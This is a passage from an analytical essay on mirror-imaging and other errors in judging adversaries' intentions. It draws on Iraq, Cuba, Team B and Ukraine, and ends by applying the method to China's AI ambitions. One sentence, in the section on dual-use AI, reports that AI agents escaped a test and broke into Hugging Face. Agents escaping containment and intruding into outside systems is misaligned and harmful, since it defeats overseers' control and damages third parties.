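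The commission considered it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons. But it criticised the way this suspicion "hardened into a presumption", so that analysts wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have them. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies decided that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, but analysts called this a cover story and treated it as further evidence of concealment.

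Under Bayes' rule, a failure to find weapons cannot support the belief that they exist. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that a country has hidden weapons, and inspectors find none. If there are no weapons, the inspectors were certain to find nothing. If there are weapons and the country hides them well, the inspectors might have had an 80 per cent chance of missing them. The odds that the weapons exist then fall from 9 to 7.2, a probability of about 88 per cent. Ten independent searches with the same result would reduce the probability to about 49 per cent. Better hiding can raise the likelihood ratio from 0.8 to at most 1, which would leave the analyst's estimate unchanged.

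In *The mother of all post-mortems*, Jervis (2017) reviews Britain's official Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war. He finds it puzzling that neither British nor American intelligence reconsidered in the last month before the invasion, when Saddam was finally cooperating with inspectors and they were finding no weapons programmes. His research on American intelligence led him to think that by the end of 2002 its officers knew war was coming whatever they wrote, and had stopped doing serious work. He only conjectures that the same was true in Britain.

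Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, both believed that Saddam would never change. As far as Jervis can tell, nobody in Blair's circle considered what relations with Iraq would be like if Saddam disarmed and stayed in power. The leaders were partly right about his intentions, because he had planned to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions were lifted, but they wrongly inferred from those intentions that he already had the weapons.

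The inquiries disagree about political pressure. The WMD Commission found no evidence that it had influenced the estimates, but relied partly on analysts' assurances that they had not altered their judgements. Analysts may not know, or may not admit, that they have changed a judgement to suit their readers. Carnegie Endowment (2004) researchers thought the shift in the estimates suggested, but did not prove, undue influence from policymakers in 2002, and noted that Vice President Cheney had repeatedly visited the CIA. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, points out that the White House was making its public case for war before the estimate existed, so a better estimate might not have prevented the invasion.

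A reader of a threat assessment should ask whether someone has seen the weapons it lists or inferred them from the adversary's character. Inferred weapons are not evidence of hostile intent, because the analyst assumed that intent when inferring them. It also helps to count sources instead of reports. Nearly everything the agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission found that daily reports on one subject could look to a president like mounting confirmation, even when they all came from the same person.

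## Mirror-imaging and how to test for it

American analysts had few reliable sources on Iraq in 2002, so they filled the gaps with their beliefs about Saddam Hussein's character. Analysts who have no clear picture of a foreign leader may instead assume that he thinks as they do. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) defines *mirror-imaging* as filling such gaps by assuming that the other side will probably do what the United States would do in its place. A sentence that begins "If I were running the Indian government" is usually an example.

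In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about South Africa, dismissed the evidence, reasoning that the country had no enemy against which a bomb would be useful. That was a sensible American view of South Africa's interests, but the South African government saw them differently and went on to build six bombs.

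Heuer accepts that mirror-imaging may be the only method left when analysts cannot find out how the other government thinks, but he warns them never to put much confidence in the result.

### Worst cases and bad characters

At least two common errors in judging an adversary work differently from mirror-imaging, though people sometimes use that term for any bad guess. One is the worst-case estimate, which leaves out the adversary's reasoning altogether. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) describes it as adding up the worst things an adversary is capable of and estimating that the adversary may do them all, regardless of the harm to its own larger aims.

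The other error is to attribute too much of an adversary's behaviour to its character. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people tend to explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. Heuer applies this to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet leaders probably saw it as a response to the danger of Islamic nationalism spreading into their country, while foreign observers were inclined to blame the regime's expansionist nature. An analyst who makes this mistake overestimates how much the adversary differs from him, which is the opposite of mirror-imaging.

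An analyst can make both mistakes in one short argument:

1. We do not intend to attack them.
2. They know that we do not.
3. Therefore they cannot be arming out of fear.
4. Therefore they are arming because they are aggressive.

In step 2 the analyst assumes that foreigners know what he knows about his own government. In step 4 he blames their character for behaviour that fear might explain. In a security dilemma, both sides can reason this way, each treating the other's arms as proof of aggression.

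### Surprise in India, alarm in Moscow

Mirror-imaging can make analysts too calm or too alarmed, depending on what they project onto the adversary. Israeli analysts were too calm in 1973, when they assumed Egypt would not start a war it could not win. American analysts were too calm about India in 1998. India's new governing party had campaigned on a promise to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal. Heuer writes that most American analysts apparently took this for campaign rhetoric and expected the threat of economic sanctions to deter India. India tested its weapons that May. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

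Heuer also suggests that the analysts overestimated American influence over India. This is a separate mistake, because an analyst could have understood how much Indian leaders wanted the bomb and still have expected sanctions to deter them. India also hid its preparations from American satellites, so analysts lacked evidence that might have corrected either mistake.

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It told its officers in London to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, but British donors were not paid. The KGB may have been projecting Soviet practice onto Britain, or it may have had a crude idea of capitalism. In November 1983 NATO's Able Archer exercise rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert.

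American agencies concluded the following May that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board decided in 1990 that the agencies had been too confident. President Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders really feared the United States, because he had thought "it must be clear to anyone that Americans were a moral people". That assumption is step 2 of the argument above. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were, so the scare is better evidence of what Reagan had assumed than of how close the two sides came to war.

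### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its military shipments to Cuba. On 19 September, in CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the American agencies concluded that Moscow's main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. Medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but the agencies thought that putting them there was "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would show a far greater willingness to take risks. They considered even a submarine base more likely. On 14 October an American aircraft photographed the missile sites.

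Sherman Kent, a former Yale historian, headed the board responsible for the estimate and defended it in a secret article in 1964. He argued that the board had not ignored any warnings. A CIA inquiry searched more than a thousand reports and picked out eight that might have pointed to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have "stopped the clock", but none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

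Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises. The analysts also thought that Moscow must know how outraged the American public and government were at having a Communist state so near. They concluded that the Soviets would not run such great risks "in Cuba of all places".

Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, examines whether this was mirror-imaging. In the simplest sense it was not, since the analysts reasoned from what the Soviet Union had done before rather than from what the United States would do. They might have done better to consider the United States, which had recently placed medium-range missiles in Turkey. The Soviet precedent was also less reassuring than they knew, since Moscow had briefly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959.

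But Smith finds that nobody seems to have checked one assumption, that the Soviets understood how angry Americans were about Castro. He says the analysts imagined a decision-maker who was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". Jack Davis, who taught generations of CIA analysts, is more sympathetic to them in an essay reprinted in Bruce (2016), *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. Many of these analysts had spent years studying how Soviet leaders behaved, and Davis thinks they had reason to resent the charge of mirror-imaging. But he adds that even such experts tend to fill the gaps in their knowledge with what would make sense to an American.

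Kent's last defence, which Smith quotes, was that "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake." He felt that the crisis had in a way vindicated the estimate, because the analysts had judged the American mood correctly and Khrushchev had not. But their task was to predict what Khrushchev would do, including his mistakes. It is also less clear now that Khrushchev made a mistake, since he withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove the American missiles from Turkey.

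A small example with invented numbers shows how a rational leader could have taken the risk. Suppose that Khrushchev would gain 50 if the United States accepted the missiles and lose 100 if it forced him to remove them, and let *p* be the chance that it would accept them. If leaving Cuba without missiles would cost him nothing, he should send them only when

50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must exceed two-thirds. But if he expected to lose 40 by doing nothing, the right-hand side becomes −40, and he should send them when *p* exceeds 40 per cent. At a *p* of one-half, an analyst who thinks that Khrushchev could safely do nothing will call the missiles reckless. Khrushchev himself would see them as the smaller of two losses.

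Later accounts agree that Khrushchev thought doing nothing was dangerous, but disagree about why. According to Davis, CIA analysts eventually learned that Khrushchev thought his hold on power would be at greater risk if he refused his military's demands to reduce the American nuclear lead. The alternatives to Cuba were expensive, and one, a crash missile-building programme, might have destabilised the economy. Smith, following the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says that Khrushchev mainly feared an American invasion of Cuba. Kent had speculated that Khrushchev saw American resolve weakening, but on Smith's account Khrushchev thought the United States was aggressive. The analysts had underrated both of these reasons for acting.

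John McCone, the CIA's director, had believed since August that the Soviets would send missiles, but he was abroad when the agencies finished their work. The State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20* appears to be his own reply, although its title describes it as a message to him. It suggested that Moscow "might take an unexpected risk" because a base in Cuba would strengthen its bargaining position everywhere else. McCone was right about the missiles, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that his method was better than Kent's.

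### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let a panel of outside experts see the agency's secret evidence and write a rival estimate of Soviet strategic aims. The panel, known as Team B and led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, accused the CIA of mirror-imaging. Many American strategists believed that nobody could win a nuclear war, so each superpower needed only enough weapons to retaliate. Team B argued that CIA analysts had wrongly attributed this belief to Soviet leaders. It thought those leaders wanted to be able to fight and win such a war and ultimately to dominate the world.

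Part of the charge was fair. In the 1960s, American estimates repeatedly underpredicted how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. Soviet military writers rejected the idea that both sides should stay vulnerable, and Warsaw Pact plans that came to light after the Cold War provided for early and heavy use of nuclear weapons in Europe.

But Team B inferred hostile aims mainly from Soviet forces, military writings and Russian history. It also sometimes treated a lack of evidence as a reason for worry. For example, it found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting submarines that didn't rely on sound, but suggested that one might be in service without the Americans knowing. American analysts later reasoned about Iraq's missing weapons in much the same way.

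| What Team B held in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. | It had about 235. |
| The Soviet build-up was intense and the CIA underrated it. | The CIA concluded in 1983 that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since about 1976. |
| Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. | Former Soviet officers told American interviewers that their leaders dreaded one. |

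In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that they too had overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces were modernising. Team B had mostly wanted to raise estimates that were already too high.

In his 1977 essay *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War*, Pipes argued that a country that had lost perhaps 60 million people to war, famine and purges since 1914 must differ from the United States in what damage it considered unacceptable. That may be true, but the difference could run either way, since people who have suffered such losses may be more afraid of another war. General Adrian Danilevich, a retired Soviet planner, recalled a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When Brezhnev had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads, he trembled and asked whether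 this was definitely an exercise.

One general's memory of an event more than twenty years earlier is not conclusive. Brezhnev could have dreaded nuclear war and still wanted to extend Soviet power by other means. But even if Team B was right that the CIA had projected American ideas onto Soviet leaders, it needed separate evidence of what those leaders thought.

### Three readings of Russia's build-up

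By early 2022 Russia had assembled well over 100,000 troops near Ukraine. American officials had been warning since the previous autumn that it might invade, and on 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to. Russia attacked six days later.

French intelligence thought a Russian invasion of Ukraine unlikely. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said in *Le Monde* that his services expected the conquest to have a "monstrous" cost and believed that Russia had other options. Their estimate of the cost was good, but they wrongly assumed that Putin shared it. He seems to have expected little resistance.

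Ukrainian officials disagreed about the threat from Russia. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said in November 2021 that Russia was preparing to attack by early 2022. In late January, the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said that Russia had not yet formed a strike force able to invade. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained the same week that talk of war was causing panic. He later said that louder warnings would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month, so his public calm is weak evidence of what he believed.

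| | Would Russia launch a full invasion? | Could it win quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| American agencies | Yes (right) | Probably (wrong) |
| French agencies | Unlikely (wrong) | No (right) |
| Ukrainian ministers in public | Not imminently (wrong) | No (right) |

The Americans had better evidence than the French, reportedly including details of the Russian war plans, so mirror-imaging may not fully explain why their forecasts differed. The Americans did not share all of their sources, and other governments, remembering Iraq in 2002, had reason to doubt conclusions they could not check. American analysts also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Putin apparently made the same mistake, so sharing it may have helped them see why he would attack.

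### When the charge of mirror-imaging holds

An analyst who mirror-images expects an adversary to act as we would, while one who infers intentions from structural position expects it to act as any state in its place would. The second approach may still involve mirror-imaging, though it sounds more objective, because the theorist may have modelled "any state" on their own. If states respond differently to the same position, an analyst who treats them as interchangeable is mirror-imaging all of them. Mearsheimer's assumption that states are rational does not solve this problem. Kent's analysts also assumed that Khrushchev was rational, but they were wrong about what he feared and expected.

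An analyst can infer much about an adversary's situation without knowing the adversary's values. An army cannot cross a strait without ships or aircraft, whatever its government believes. Japan's oil in 1941 would have lasted about two years whatever the cabinet's motives, and any cabinet could see that the navy would grow weaker as it waited. An American analyst could work this out by imagining himself in Tokyo. But whether Japan's leaders would rather fight a stronger enemy than give up China depended on their values, which he could not learn that way. Acheson in effect tried to, and decided that no rational Japanese would choose war.

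An inference is mirror-imaging if it depends on a premise about what the adversary wants, believes or is willing to risk, and the only support for that premise is that the analyst or his own government would want, believe or risk the same. It is not mirror-imaging if the conclusion would follow under any plausible aims, or if separate evidence about this adversary supports the premise.

Evidence about many other states is an intermediate case. Someone who cites five centuries of alliances, as Levy and Thompson do, is relying on more than introspection. But most of those alliances were between European powers, so they are a better guide to Germany's intentions than to China's.

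An analyst can apply this by changing the adversary's supposed aims, beliefs and tolerance for risk one at a time, within a plausible range, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. In the Cuban example, changing only the assumption about how bad doing nothing would be reduced the threshold from 67 to 40 per cent, so a confident forecast needed evidence of how bad Khrushchev thought it would be. An American should make the same check before concluding that China's leaders must be racing to build superintelligence because American companies are.

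### The substitution test

An analyst can also put his own country, or an ally, in the adversary's place. Sanderson did this informally in 1907 when he imagined how the British Empire looked to a foreigner reading British newspapers. A more systematic version has four steps:

1. Write the inference as a general rule, without naming any country.
2. List the states that meet its conditions, including one's own state and its allies.
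3. See whether the rule brands any of them hostile.
4. If it brands a state that is not hostile, either drop the rule or add the fact that sets the adversary apart, and run the test again.

A state that has enough material for many nuclear bombs, and the skill to build them, does not necessarily intend to build one. Iran met these conditions in 2025, but so did Japan, which owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. It keeps nearly 9 tonnes of that at home, enough for about a thousand bombs at the usual estimate of 8 kilograms each, yet few Americans think that Japan is about to build a bomb.

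An analyst could reply that Japan declares its plutonium and lets inspectors check it, while Iran built enrichment sites in secret. That is a good reply, but it relies on Iran's conduct, so the analyst is no longer inferring intention from capability alone.

In Crowe's day, the United States would have been an awkward case for the rule that a rising power able to dominate its region is hostile to Britain. It had a larger economy than Germany, was building a powerful fleet and had recently taken the Philippines from Spain. It came to dominate its region, much as Mearsheimer's theory predicts, but it fought on Britain's side in both world wars. The test therefore separates the rule's two claims, that such a state will seek regional dominance and that it will be hostile to a particular country.

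The test can also help estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If six out of ten friendly states in a similar position have large modern fleets, the ratio for such a fleet cannot exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, even if every hostile state has one.

A weakness of the test is that the analyst has to decide which states are harmless, and he will probably include his own, though other governments may disagree. If the rule classifies his own country as hostile, he should at least consider that its neighbours may see a real threat he has missed.

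### Checking assumptions and competing hypotheses

Nobody can question every assumption, so Heuer suggests starting with those that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. Analysts should ask what could make such an assumption out of date, and how they know this has not already happened. Smith thinks such a check in 1962 would have raised the question of how well Moscow understood American feelings about Castro. It might even have led Washington to tell the Soviets about them outright.

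Analysts also need to let new evidence count against an assumption. Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, in all of which a broad belief about the enemy prevailed over contradictory signs of preparation. But Ben-Zvi chose cases in which intelligence had failed, so they cannot show how often such a belief is correct and the signs are misleading.

Heuer's best-known method is the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, or ACH. It has eight steps:

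1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things one would expect to see but does not.
3. Put the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and judge how well each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Refine the hypotheses and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
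5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove each hypothesis.
6. See how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

Heuer usually marks the table with pluses and minuses but also allows probabilities. A simplified table for Cuba in mid-September 1962 might look like this, with invented figures for how probable each item was under each hypothesis.

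| Evidence | Moscow wants only to defend Cuba | Moscow is also bringing nuclear missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-aircraft missiles arrive | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Moscow denies needing a missile base abroad | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Photographs show no nuclear missiles | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the items are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is (0.9 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.9) × (0.8 / 1.0) = 0.9. An analyst who began with a 10 per cent chance of nuclear missiles would end at about 9 per cent. Nearly all of his confidence would come from his starting belief about Soviet caution rather than the evidence. If he then received a believable report of a very long missile on a Cuban road, and such a report was fifteen times as likely with the missiles there as without them, his estimate would rise to 60 per cent.

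Heuer called ACH a "proven process" in 1999, but later experiments have mostly been disappointing. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) studied 50 intelligence analysts, about half of whom had just learned ACH and used it. The analysts estimated the probability that a stranger belonged to each of four invented tribes, based on how common various traits were in each tribe. The ACH group was better at judging how useful the information was, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the group that used no particular method.

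A statistical correction worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey basic rules, such as adding up to 100 per cent, and then averaged the answers of several analysts. This cut the average error by 61 per cent. In a later experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found that neither ACH nor a step-by-step version of Bayes' rule improved accuracy. Filling in likelihood ratios, including those in the table above, may therefore not make people better forecasters.

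An earlier experiment by Lehner and colleagues (2008) was more encouraging. ACH reduced participants' tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among those who had never worked as intelligence analysts.

These experiments do not directly test whether ACH prevents mirror-imaging. In the tribes experiment, the researchers supplied the hypotheses and the frequencies. In 1962 and 1973, the hard part was thinking of the right hypothesis and guessing how a foreign leader saw his choices. The first two steps of ACH might help with that, but the method cannot supply a hypothesis that none of the analysts has thought of.

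### Regional experts and red teams

People who know a country can supply some of the context that an outsider would otherwise guess at. In *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community*, Johnston (2005) recalls that as an American student in 1989, when Chinese students were occupying Tiananmen Square, he wrongly expected the people of Beijing to support them and soldiers not to fire on them. The army cleared the square by force, and most of the city stayed at home. He later did fieldwork in China as an anthropologist and talked to hundreds of people. Crowds of chanting students reminded many of them of the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s, when young radicals had terrorised the country.

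Experts can absorb the perspective of the country they study. Heuer recalls that when Soviet and Chinese troops clashed in 1969, CIA specialists on the Soviet Union thought the Chinese were being provocative, while specialists on China blamed the Russians. Experts can also be slow to notice that the country they study has changed. Davis quotes a senior analyst who saw "a nearly perfect correlation" in 1989 between colleagues' depth of expertise and the time they took to recognise what was happening in Eastern Europe.

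A *red team* is a group that plays the adversary. Johnston joined one at the US Defense Department that had eleven members. Seven had doctorates, but only one had grown up in the adversary's region. The team's imaginary enemy often behaved like an educated, middle-class American. The member from the region kept interrupting to say that "they wouldn't do that", but had trouble persuading the others because he lacked their academic credentials.

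Kent doubted red teams for a related reason. According to Smith, he thought a group told to imitate an enemy would not necessarily succeed. Heuer is more hopeful, provided that people act out the roles with others rather than just imagine what a foreign leader would think.

*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) gives some support to Heuer's distinction. Participants predicted the outcomes of nine real conflicts, including disputes over pay and water. When they thought carefully about the parties' roles, naval postgraduate students were right 31 per cent of the time and undergraduates 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. When students acted out the roles and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

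The students in these simulations had no special knowledge of the people they played, so their success suggests that decisions depend partly on the situation and on how the parties respond to each other, which outsiders can partly reproduce. But few of the nine conflicts were between states, and none of the students had as much to lose as Khrushchev or Sadat.

### The irrational adversary

An analyst trying to avoid mirror-imaging can go too far and assume that the adversary thinks nothing like him. Anything the adversary does may then look irrational. In 2002 Saddam Hussein let other governments believe he might have weapons he did not have, which helped bring on an invasion. Davis says Saddam feared Iran learning of his weakness more than he feared the Americans. The judgement was disastrous, but a frightened ruler with a hostile neighbour could make it without being irrational. Davis also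 reports that Sadat believed in 1973 that he would lose power if he did not risk a war.

If an assessor believes an adversary is irrational and might do anything for no reason, the adversary's troop movements and concessions also reveal very little about its plans. A government that believes this may give up on deterrence, since threats work only on someone who can weigh them, and may decide to attack first.

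When a foreign government does something that looks senseless, an analyst can ask which belief or fear would make it sensible, and look for evidence that its leaders hold that belief or fear. For Saddam, that would have meant finding out what he said about Iran in private. If the analyst finds no such evidence, the leader may have blundered, as Kent believed of Khrushchev, or his government may have acted without a plan. Heuer warns that analysts tend to mistake muddle, accident or bargaining between departments for central direction.

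## Inferring the intentions of rival states in AI

Many American officials and technology executives believe China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Other observers think China mainly wants AI for its factories and hospitals. No published Chinese plan shows which view is right, so both camps argue from what China owns, where those assets are, and what its officials and companies say.

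The inference claim needs little rewording to fit AI:

1. China has, or will soon have, the means to build AI as advanced as anyone's.
2. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a great advantage over the rest.
3. A state that could get there first, and would gain by it, will try.
4. Therefore China intends to dominate other states with AI.

The third premise is again the hardest to defend, but the second is also weaker than it was for Crowe. A German navy that controlled the sea could have starved Britain, but nobody knows whether the first state with superintelligence would gain lasting power over the others or only an economic advantage for a few months until they caught up.

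### Data centres, power and chip plants

An AI model is a computer file that a government can copy across an ocean in hours and use to attack a foreign network from almost anywhere. Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient is therefore close to zero for this kind of attack. If a state refrains from cyberattacks on distant countries, this is slightly better evidence of its intentions than if it refrains from land attacks on them, because distance cannot explain its restraint in cyberspace, though fear of retaliation still can.

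The location of data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI, mostly reflects the price of electricity. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou Li 周力, 2026), a Chinese essay on AI and world order, gives two European examples. The Dutch company Nebius is building a centre in southern Finland, where power is clean and the outside air cools the machines. In April 2026, OpenAI paused a large project in north-east England, where industrial electricity cost about four times as much as in Finland and a grid connection could take three to eight years. China's national programme sends computing work from the crowded east to energy-rich regions in the west.

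The Chinese company Tencent keeps servers in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou, which has a cool climate and cheap hydroelectric power. A company with no military customers might have chosen Guizhou for the same reasons. An analyst who ignored power prices could easily see a threat in the tunnels, which might look like a military bunker.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's best AI chips, and its main plants are about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast. These plants are better evidence of China's fears than of an intention to invade Taiwan. China depends on a supplier it does not control, and Washington can cut off that supply. People sometimes argue that the plants also give Beijing a motive to invade, but Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before the island made any chips. The plants also rely on foreign machines, materials and engineers, so an invader would probably capture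 idle buildings. Meierding found that the difficulty of profiting from captured oilfields deterred states from fighting for them, and a chip plant is much easier to ruin than an oil well.

### What outsiders can count and what they cannot

*Compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI, is the easiest part of AI capability to observe from outside. Satellites can photograph data centres and their cooling equipment. Power lines and substations indicate roughly how much electricity a site draws, and trade records show some of the chips a country has bought.

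Zhou gives the Finnish site a capacity of 75 megawatts and room for 60,000 chips, or about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. An analyst who knew only the power supply of a similar site could therefore estimate the number of chips. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40 per cent of its top speed, and works on one model for 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds:

60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.6 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ operations

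This estimate is an upper limit on the computation the site could use to train a single model in that time. The owner may be using the same chips to answer customers' questions, which looks much the same from above. The estimate also leaves out the efficiency of the company's algorithms, which photographs can't show. If the company has found a training method twice as efficient as its rivals', its model may be as good as one that took them 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

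The gap between compute and capability has already been large. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, though DeepSeek probably had access to far less compute. *Distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, may partly explain this. The American AI company Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. Brookings thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, because the Chinese companies have also published innovations of their own.

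Released models are the other good source. Most leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and test them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked fourth of 189 models in one independent comparison cited by Zhou. The best American models are mostly closed, so an analyst in Beijing can send them questions but can't inspect their weights. American analysts can therefore study Chinese models more closely than Chinese analysts can study the best American ones.

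A released model shows only the minimum a developer can do, because the developer may have a stronger one it has not released. Outsiders also cannot see what a government intends to do with a model, and the government itself may not have decided.

### One model, many uses

Inspectors can learn something about a government's aims from how highly it enriches uranium. AI has no comparable indicator. The same chips and training methods can produce a model that tutors children or one that finds flaws in a power company's software, and often a single model can do both. Even the search for flaws may be defensive, because the company needs to find them as much as an attacker does.

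An incident in July 2026 shows how close the defensive and offensive uses of AI are. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. NDTV's *Explained* reports that Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. A model that can reconstruct an attack can probably also help someone carry one out.

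Suppose that 95 per cent of states with hostile plans, and 90 per cent of states without them, would build a model that is good at finding software flaws if they could. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06, compared with 6 for the landing craft in the earlier example. Learning that a rival has such a model should therefore hardly change anyone's mind about whether it has hostile plans.

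AI belongs in the half of Jervis's table where offensive and defensive forces look the same. Whether it belongs in his worst case, where attackers also have the advantage, depends on whether an early lead in AI would be decisive. A government that believes an early lead would be decisive has reason to hurry even if it only wants security.

Military organisation is better evidence of a state's intentions than the technology is. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Such a command has no civilian use, but its existence does not show whether the drones are for conquest or defence. A state without one could also copy a commercial model onto military computers in an afternoon. Because the warning time could be that short, the precaution claim is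 stronger for AI than it was for battleships, which took Germany years to build.

### The case that China wants to lead

ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), an unclassified survey released on 18 March, calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" to the United States, as quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The description of China concerns its capability. The previous year's assessment went further, saying that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030.

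China's own documents supported that claim. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI was the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay published that June in a Communist Party journal, *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿, 2026), raised the question of how China could move from following other countries' innovations to leading.

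All of this is good evidence that China wants to be ahead in AI, but weaker evidence that it wants to use a lead to dominate anyone. France and South Korea also have national plans to become AI powers. Chen runs a security service, which gives him reason to describe AI as a struggle, just as the British Chiefs of Staff had reason to write about weapons.

Chinese developers have been more explicit than the government about where AI may go. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to a general lack of interest in AGI. Wu said in 2025 that AGI would be only the beginning and that the goal was superintelligence able to improve itself. This process, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, is called *recursive self-improvement*. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), collects later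 statements. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

The post suggests that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but have not absorbed the idea of AI far beyond it. Wu's speech is some evidence against that view, though one speech shows little about what his engineers believe. Executives also want to impress investors, and a company that hoped only to sell software might make the same promises.

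Chinese AI companies don't speak for Beijing. In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter on Chinese views of AI, logogram observes that these companies work under pressure from the party-state but that officials don't fully control them. Treating Zhipu's plans as the Chinese government's would be the same mistake as treating OpenAI's plans as Washington's, which an American would notice at once.

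### The case that China wants something else

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was in a national race to AGI or superintelligence. He wrote that Chinese policy had concentrated on practical uses and economic growth, and that the idea of a race for decisive advantage came mostly from Americans. He also warned that American efforts to win such a race could persuade Beijing to enter it.

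Brookings describes several Chinese races, but to other destinations:

- *Efficiency*: getting more performance from fewer chips, for example by storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs half the memory.
- *Adoption*: giving models away so that developers around the world build on them, then charging for support and other services.
- *Physical integration*: putting AI into cars, phones, delivery vehicles and humanoid robots, which China can manufacture cheaply.

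Government policy also favours putting AI to practical use. The "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education and research, and the latest five-year plan makes robots and other machines with AI a target industry. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites official figures that more than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers use AI and over 600 million people use generative AI. The newspaper has reason to publish flattering numbers, but its choice of numbers is still informative, because a government whose main goal was superintelligence would have less reason to count how many manufacturers use AI.

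Statements of good will are less useful as evidence of a state's intentions. In *From digital to embodied intelligence*, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told Lin and Chen that "China isn't seeking competition with any nation." He would probably have said this whatever China's intentions were, and it contradicts the state security minister's description of AI as a battleground.

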